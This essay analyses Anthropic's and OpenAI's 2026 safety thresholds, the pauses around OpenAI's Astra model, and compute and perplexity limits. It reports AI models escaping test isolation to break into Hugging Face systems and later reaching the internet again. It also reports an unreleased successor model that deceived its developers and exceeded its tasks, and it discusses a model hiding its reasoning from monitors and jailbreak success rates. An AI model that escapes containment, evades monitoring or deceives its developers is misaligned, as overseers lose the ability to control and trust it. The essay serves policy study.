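No row in the table covers the case where several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the industry in roughly these terms in November 2026, when he wrote that the leading US companies were "rarely more than a few months apart". Under those conditions, probably neither of the two commitments to delay would apply.

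### Honesty and broken promises

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0 but later came to agree with it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and, in its own view, lose its influence over the field. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the third option. They had never thought a pause likely, and the exception had always made the promise conditional.

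They also report an argument from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic. If crossing a threshold triggers a very expensive response, the company has a reason not to find that it has crossed one. The promise then makes matters worse, because outsiders get a false picture of the risk.

They worried most about losing public pressure, because releasing a model in breach of a promise to pause would attract much more scrutiny, and perhaps regulation, than publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead. They also feared that other companies would copy the looser commitments without the reports, and argued that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

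Mowshowitz agreed that it was better to admit the change in advance than to break the rule when it applied, but said Anthropic had still broken promises that people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was so unworkable, and that the company should answer for having published it. He recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, said the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more open to compulsory ones.

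Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the new version, conceded that the company's early statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He thought that specifying sharp thresholds years ahead had proved extremely hard, and that the first versions contained ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". He also recalled that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was open to much of the staff by January 2025. Anthropic had made no formal decision by then, but the version it published that May still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy. The public learned of the change in February 2026, more than a year after the discussion had begun, which weakens the defence that Anthropic was open about it.

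Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had never believed in the policy, and said that AI companies go back on expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due". But the commitment to pause seems to have been a real limit at ASL-3, where the requirements were written down and the cost of meeting them was moderate. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous material, and it had them running when Opus 4 was ready. Yudkowsky's description fits the higher levels much better, because there Anthropic had promised to meet requirements it had not defined, and it gave up the promise before it had to define them.

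Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern, that without a fixed threshold, danger might build up gradually and never set off an alarm. A threshold gives people a single moment when they have to stop and look.

### A release that no threshold governed

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations instead of releasing it generally, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Go/no-go thresholds are supposed to produce decisions like this one, but no written threshold required it.

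The policy in force at the time had thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that earlier versions had listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment", and that version 3.0 removed the reference without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic might have come to think such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Within two months, Anthropic withheld its strongest model because of the risk of cyberattacks.

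The thresholds that did exist would not have required a limited release either. If a model crossed them, they called for safeguards, monitoring and reports, with delay only in the competitive situations described above. Anthropic limited the release at its own discretion, which in this case worked better than the written rules because it covered a danger they had left out. But this gave outsiders no standard for judging when a later model with similar skills could go on general sale.

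### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

The revisions that followed were narrower. Version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, clarified what counted as doubling the rate of AI progress and stated that Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2, of 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and required the Trust to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold now depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing such weapons.

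Version 3.4, of 8 July, changed the research threshold again. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other causes kept the overall pace steady or falling, because the threshold was meant to detect AI progress that feeds on itself. It admitted that this idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". The same version reduced the guaranteed circulation of fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. In early December 2026, Anthropic still listed 3.4 as the current version.

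All these changes went through the same procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose an amendment, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it does not have to give advance notice.

### Meeting a threshold after the pause had gone

In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not crossed the research threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. AP (2026) reported the outside finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

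METR had extensive access to unpublished data and could state its main conclusions freely. However, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. Readers could therefore learn METR's conclusions but could not check much of its reasoning.

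Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to go public and had to describe its risks to investors. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, the company warned in a filing of 2 November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards, and that it might rewrite the policy. The version filed a week earlier did not include the warning about the threshold.

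On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a further filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that the finding rested on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling of progress as well as an observed one. But the consequences are unclear, because compulsory outside review and the commitments to delay are tied to a highly capable model, and Anthropic had not named a model that met the threshold.

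Before February 2026, Anthropic defined its higher research threshold, AI R&D-5, as a doubling of this kind. On reaching it, the company would have had to produce safeguards beyond ASL-3 or stop, unless it used the exception. Under version 3.4, the finding mainly called for the research, logging and reporting already under way. So Anthropic gave up the pause about nine months before it declared that it had reached one of the thresholds the pause had covered.

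Critics can fairly say that Anthropic dropped the promise shortly before it would have become binding. The events also support Karnofsky's point about incentives, since Anthropic announced the threshold crossing when doing so no longer obliged it to stop. That support is weaker than it looks, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks, and may have commercial reasons too if investors see faster research as a strength.

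### The November statement and the six-week delay

In November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety publicly declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested at the company's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with Anthropic in the months before, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. The commitment to pause that Anthropic withdrew had covered much the same danger through its AI R&D-5 threshold.

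On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the aim was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers and users intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company had also held back the general release of some finished models until its misuse classifiers were good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of another. In September, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions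 By Agents* (2026), it had paused some training and testing after its AI agents took unauthorised actions.

These decisions are evidence against the view that Anthropic will never slow down once a promise no longer binds it. In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether a six-week delay qualifies is debatable. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race, and Nolan reported that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. But Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected much harm to the business.

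Like the pause Anthropic committed to in 2023, the delay was meant to hold back a model until the company's protections caught up. But this time Anthropic chose when to delay, how long to wait and what standard to meet before resuming. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considered stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought developers could make AI safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever changed its mind about that. This commitment states what Anthropic would do, but not what it would measure, what level would trigger the stop or how it would test for that level.

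## OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack capability

Anthropic had not yet written the safeguards for its higher levels when it withdrew its commitment to pause. OpenAI had made a comparable commitment, also without specifying the safeguards, and that commitment was still in force in August 2026, when OpenAI's model Astra approached the Critical threshold for cyberattack capability. Over the next four weeks, OpenAI paused part of the work on Astra, declared that the model had crossed the threshold, judged its new safeguards good enough and released the model.

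### High and Critical

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines two capability levels. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of route with no ready precedent. High models need safeguards before release. Critical models also need them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release them, because people inside or outside the company might misuse the model, or it might cause damage on its own.

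For cyberattacks, OpenAI set its High threshold at the point where a model removes the bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks. A model qualifies if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) for many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can take a broad goal and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish. OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could hack military systems, industrial systems, or OpenAI's own systems.

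This capability is easier to measure than most because testers can attack a real browser on an isolated machine and see whether the attack works. There is no safe equivalent for biological weapons. The threshold is less exact about the number of systems a model must be able to attack, since "many" could mean five or five hundred.

The response to a Critical model was the weak part. OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework did not contain that standard. Its examples of safeguards and its list of security practices were for High models only. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. The framework gave the same instruction for the Critical levels for biological weapons and for AI that improves itself, and it had no Critical standard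 for those either.

OpenAI had therefore defined when it would stop but left itself to decide later when it could start again. The framework's general test, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, is as vague for Critical models as for High ones. For each release, staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure those safeguards. They set the pass marks for these measurements after the model has been built.

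### The competitor clause

OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards would still have to be more protective than the other developer's, and it would have to provide information to support that claim. Anthropic had written a similar exception into its policy six months earlier.

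The reasoning is that once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, strict safeguards on a second system prevent less harm. OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but it sets only a relative limit. If every developer had such a clause, they could all end up with safeguards only slightly stricter than those of the least careful developer.

OpenAI did not use this clause to justify releasing Astra. But competition can also affect a decision less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which should reveal such an influence, but it may redact or summarise what it publishes.

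### Two causes for the pauses of August 2026

In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, the level below Critical, according to a short Bloomberg item (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High for cyberattacks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how it complied with Californian and European law, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

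In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped its leading models from running research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then let the work resume piece by piece under stricter rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

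On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of testing it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

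On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause in training. The company said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards. It also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) described this change as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

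OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

| What OpenAI stopped | Main cause | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models running research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident, July | Each task resumed once it met stricter rules |
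| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security controls | Possible Critical capability, 7 August | Each task resumed once it complied |
| The largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra | Both | Restarted 28 August |

The two-week pause is the best known of these. OpenAI wrote in September that it followed the Hugging Face incident and served to harden the company's training systems. The pause is easy to credit to the threshold instead, because Fortune (2026) reported it beside the finding about Astra, and OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also noted that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

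The threshold itself had a smaller effect, but OpenAI's documents show some of it. After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After 7 August, it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also encrypted saved copies of the model and added alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it, then restricted its internal use for a period.

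It is debatable whether this was a halt, because OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of the new controls and continued smaller-scale training. A strict reader could say that the framework required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra. OpenAI could reply that on 7 August it had not yet found that Astra was Critical, and that by the time it did, it had specified the controls. The answer depends on whether those controls met a Critical standard, and only OpenAI could say what that standard was.

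### Establishing that Astra had crossed

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far less output, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it also discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

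A browser and an operating system may not count as "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not say how many would be enough. It based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole, and that conclusion was cautious and convincing. A working attack on an unknown flaw is direct evidence of the capability, whereas Anthropic's trials with written bioweapon plans were several steps away from the harm. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a finding in 25 days, while Anthropic had gone more than a year without a finding for biological weapons.

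The measure and the test thus worked reasonably well. OpenAI then had to decide, without a written standard, whether its safeguards were good enough.

### The evidence for release

OpenAI set out what the safeguards had to achieve in the same document that declared the threshold met. They had to "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to find unknown flaws in critical systems or to attack well-protected targets. They also had to detect and contain harmful actions the model took without permission, and OpenAI required a "very high standard" of alignment as well. These requirements are the closest thing to a Critical standard in the announcements of that period, and OpenAI published them on the same day it declared them satisfied.

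It supported that judgement mainly by comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreak requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems in a test based on the Hugging Face incident | 56% | none |
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | none |
| Tried to get round warnings and other barriers at work | 64% | 19% |

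The improvement in refusals is real but overstated. According to the system card, OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts using attacking models that it had told to defeat its earlier models, so it expected the earlier models to score badly. The 91.5% figure probably comes from this set, in which half of the prompts resembled ones that Astra had trained on. The other half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

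The remaining 8.5% also matters, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently with that probability, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%.

This overstates the danger. The prompts were unusually hard, and real attempts are not independent. In normal use, a request that gets past the model must also get past separate classifiers, which OpenAI left out of its jailbreak tests. But a refusal rate alone cannot establish that the risk is low enough. For that, OpenAI would need to estimate how often determined attackers get through all the safeguards combined, and how much damage they could then do.

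The test based on the incident gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking something outside the task. Sol attempted this in 56% of runs (55.4% in the system card) and Astra in none. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI did not build training exercises to match the test, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The result is therefore some evidence that the effect of those penalties carried over to a new setting.

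However, the test covered only one setting, with two planted targets. According to the system card, the absence of attacks there does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. OpenAI expanded its account of these limitations on 9 September. Its own test of workplace barriers supports the caution, since Astra tried to get round them in 19% of runs even though they were mostly low-stakes.

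Monitoring was supposed to catch what training missed. Automated detectors check the model's activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems and then to staff. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20% to the computing power used for the activity it monitors. Constantin called that "a fifth of the machine", which is too high unless OpenAI monitors everything its computers do. If monitored activity took up half of a company's computing power, monitoring would add 10% to the total. Even so, OpenAI was continuously devoting a substantial amount of computing power to safety.

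Astra also made this safeguard less reliable. The monitors depend partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that this happened mostly under instruction, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

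The same problem affects one of the more reassuring results. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with Sol. But it identified misbehaviour by examining the model's written reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, part of the drop could be due to misbehaviour the graders missed. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how large that part might be.

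OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most dangerous skills. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with vetted defenders to follow. Accounts that OpenAI considered risky got a model that refused more requests. OpenAI warned ordinary users that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Limiting access may have reduced the risk of misuse more dependably than the refusal training, because it does not depend on the model refusing harmful requests.

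OpenAI thus had a good case that Astra was safer than Sol in most of the ways it tested, although Astra was harder to monitor. But Sol was a High model, and Astra could do more damage when a safeguard failed, so a lower failure rate did not necessarily mean a lower risk. If Astra misbehaved half as often but each failure did three times the harm, the expected harm would be 50% higher. OpenAI's announcement included no such estimate.

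### Did the threshold work?

There is a good argument that the threshold worked. OpenAI had defined a level of danger in writing more than a year earlier, noticed when a model might have reached it, told the public the next day, and restricted work on its most valuable product. It required more monitoring despite the drawbacks and held back the model's most dangerous uses. Without a written threshold, a company could easily have treated a model unusually good at finding software flaws as simply a better product.

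The opposing argument is that OpenAI controlled how the restriction ended. It wrote the safeguards, chose the tests, judged the results sufficient and then released a model it had been waiting to sell. The executive who decides on a release also approves changes to the framework. OpenAI had mentioned working with governments and safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, but neither had a vote in the decision. OpenAI was still carrying out a new round of red-teaming when it announced that the safeguards were sufficient.

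Accounts also conflicted on whether the internal check on that decision still existed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounted a Financial Times report that in July the company had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

OpenAI could have written a provisional standard and revised it during the almost sixteen months between publishing the framework and the first warning about Astra. For about six of those months, it was already treating models as High. Outsiders would then have been able to see what changed when a model was waiting for release. A standard written in April 2025 might still have been poor, because OpenAI based its most informative behavioural test on a later incident and broadened its monitoring in August because of what it had just learned. Anthropic had left its upper safety levels blank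 for a similar reason.

The threshold served as a warning but did very little to constrain the release decision, because OpenAI wrote the release condition and judged whether Astra met it within the same few weeks.

The second problem became more serious in September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that an agent in training had again reached the internet from an environment meant to contain it, despite the security improvements made after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

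This second failure happened in a research environment, not a product, so it does not show that releasing Astra was a mistake. But the framework requires adequate safeguards during a Critical model's development as well as at release, and OpenAI had restarted its large run three weeks earlier, believing its environment was ready.

The episode also shows that outsiders can compare a company's response with a published number, but not with a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was a false alarm. In September, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. Outsiders can compare that delay with the 30-minute limit, though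 they may not know whether the alert belonged to the highest category.

More basically, the Critical threshold did not cover the model that caused the most serious trouble that summer. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, so the models that broke into Hugging Face were officially below that level. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The framework applies to a model still in development only when OpenAI forecasts that it might pose a severe risk, so a poor forecast can leave a dangerous model outside the rules.

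The framework's entry for High cyber capability warned that a model able to get past OpenAI's isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. But the framework called for High safeguards against such behaviour only for large-scale internal use, and the incident happened during a test.

### The standard after the release

In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, it said it would update the framework because of a model that might have reached that threshold. On 28 September, nearly four weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described the new framework as work in progress. It offered early guidelines instead, and argued that companies should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement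 learning. It also acknowledged that making these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had strengthened its containment, used its strongest models to look for ways out of it, and resumed training. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the fullest account so far of how the company handles a model from training to release.

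According to 日本時事新聞, that document divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and the model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff use the model in their work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment tests, classifiers and monitoring. After release, OpenAI also investigates misuse across accounts.

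Some of this is concrete enough to serve as a standard that an auditor could check. OpenAI now trains its leading models without an internet connection, monitors all their activity in research, and has a central control that can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures are much stricter than anything in the April 2025 framework, which suggests that the events of the summer changed the company's practice more than its rules.

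But describing the safeguards in use does not set a Critical standard, which would state how well they must work before OpenAI may train or release a Critical model. OpenAI may have written such a standard for its own use, but it is unclear whether it has published one or replaced the April 2025 framework. That framework leaves the standard unspecified for cyberattacks, and also for models that could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen or produce a generation's worth of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

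### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in completing tasks without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

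OpenAI made this costly decision less than four weeks after releasing the previous version. The decision is evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI will always find its own safeguards sufficient. It also concerned the kind of danger that the Hugging Face incident had exposed, which comes from how a model behaves and not only from what it can do.

OpenAI had published only a loose version of the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. The Preparedness Framework has no capability level for deception, which appears in a list of research topics as one way a model might undermine its safeguards. The framework also suggests arguments that OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm, including that the model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming, or that it consistently follows its instructions. The framework presents these as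 examples, not requirements, and does not specify how much deception is too much.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra is more specific about tests. In one set of coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In another test, OpenAI gave the models a task that needed a search tool but made the tool unavailable, and Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to admit that it couldn't use the tool. Such comparisons show which model is more honest, but they do not establish how honest a model must be before release. OpenAI may have had exact pass marks for GPT-6.1 Astra in its internal alignment tests, or relied on the judgement of the people who read the results.

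OpenAI's framework would probably still have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra. If the model was at least as good at cyberattacks as its predecessor, it was a Critical model, and OpenAI had to show that its safeguards would hold even if the model acted against its instructions. That is very hard to show for a model that deceives its developers and goes beyond its assigned tasks. On this reading, OpenAI enforced its own rule, but under the rule's wording it could also have argued that monitoring made up for the model's behaviour. If it had released the model on that basis, outsiders would have had little in the published framework to support a claim that it had broken its commitment.

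## Industry-wide limits: training compute, perplexity and government review

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own thresholds, judged their own models and could revise the rules as a model approached a threshold. A limit on every developer would be harder for any one company to rewrite, and a company that slowed down to comply would not fall behind its competitors. Governments have so far based such limits on the computation used in training and, in the United States in 2026, on officials' judgement of particular models. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another basis, a score for how well a model predicts text.

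### Compute thresholds in European and American law

A developer can forecast a language model's training compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The term means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents and protect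 the model against theft.

The American figure of 10^26 first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made developers report on their training, safety tests and security. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California used the same figure that September in its frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York used it in its RAISE Act. In California, a company that has trained a model above 10^26 must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a report with each new model of that size. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks.

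Crossing either number does not stop a release. The European Commission can use separate powers to make a company restrict or withdraw a model, but the operation count alone only brings extra duties.

Both figures reflect the models of 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the European figure covered the strongest model of the day and very few others. The American figure was higher than the training compute of any model then known, so it would apply only to later ones.

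The two laws differ more in how officials can update them. The Commission can change the European figure itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to make them.

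### How a compute threshold ages

The computation needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods and better data. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, then after t years it takes

10^26 ÷ 6^t.

If the training compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, matching today's 10^26-operation model would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The two-year figure is well below both legal thresholds, and the compute needed would fall below the European one after about 15 months. The sixfold rate is uncertain, but even at threefold a year, reaching the European threshold would take only 25 months.

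Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, Anthropic had been asking since June for a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

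In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes training after the first, text-prediction stage. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations, which the word "most" allows. If they did, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under California law and still has to publish its framework. But the law requires a report at release only for models above that threshold, so Anthropic would not have had to publish one for several of its leading models. It publishes system cards regardless, but a less forthcoming company could legally release such models without a report.

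Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would help for the same 15 months, assuming a sixfold annual gain. It would also cover more models that are nowhere near the frontier, since Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. California's revenue test would spare small companies the heaviest duties, but it would not exempt a large company's older or weaker models.

Kaplan went further and suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one training run. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A company's total spending on research may therefore be a better indicator of its progress than the size of its largest run.

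In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose capping the total compute a company spends on improving AI capabilities, which requires a definition of such work. The simplest definition counts everything the company does. Nobody could evade it, but it would also restrict safety research and outside access to models. Their narrower definition exempts some of that work and, in doubtful cases, counts an activity as capabilities research. Such a cap would become outdated more slowly than a limit on single training runs, though better algorithms would still let companies achieve more with the same compute. It would also be harder to check, because auditors would have to judge what each experiment was for, not just add up the compute used in one training run.

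### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposal

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then use perplexity to measure how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Better algorithms improve this score because it measures the result of training instead of the compute used.

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these probabilities is the cube root of 1/64, which is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as if there were four equally likely tokens to choose from. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for the first model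 and 0.69 for the second.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's perplexity scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued for perplexity as a measure that developers could share. He acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the data for METR. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then.

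Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity fell to roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he did not know what they would be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a log-perplexity of 0.732 in November, so at the recent rate of improvement a successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

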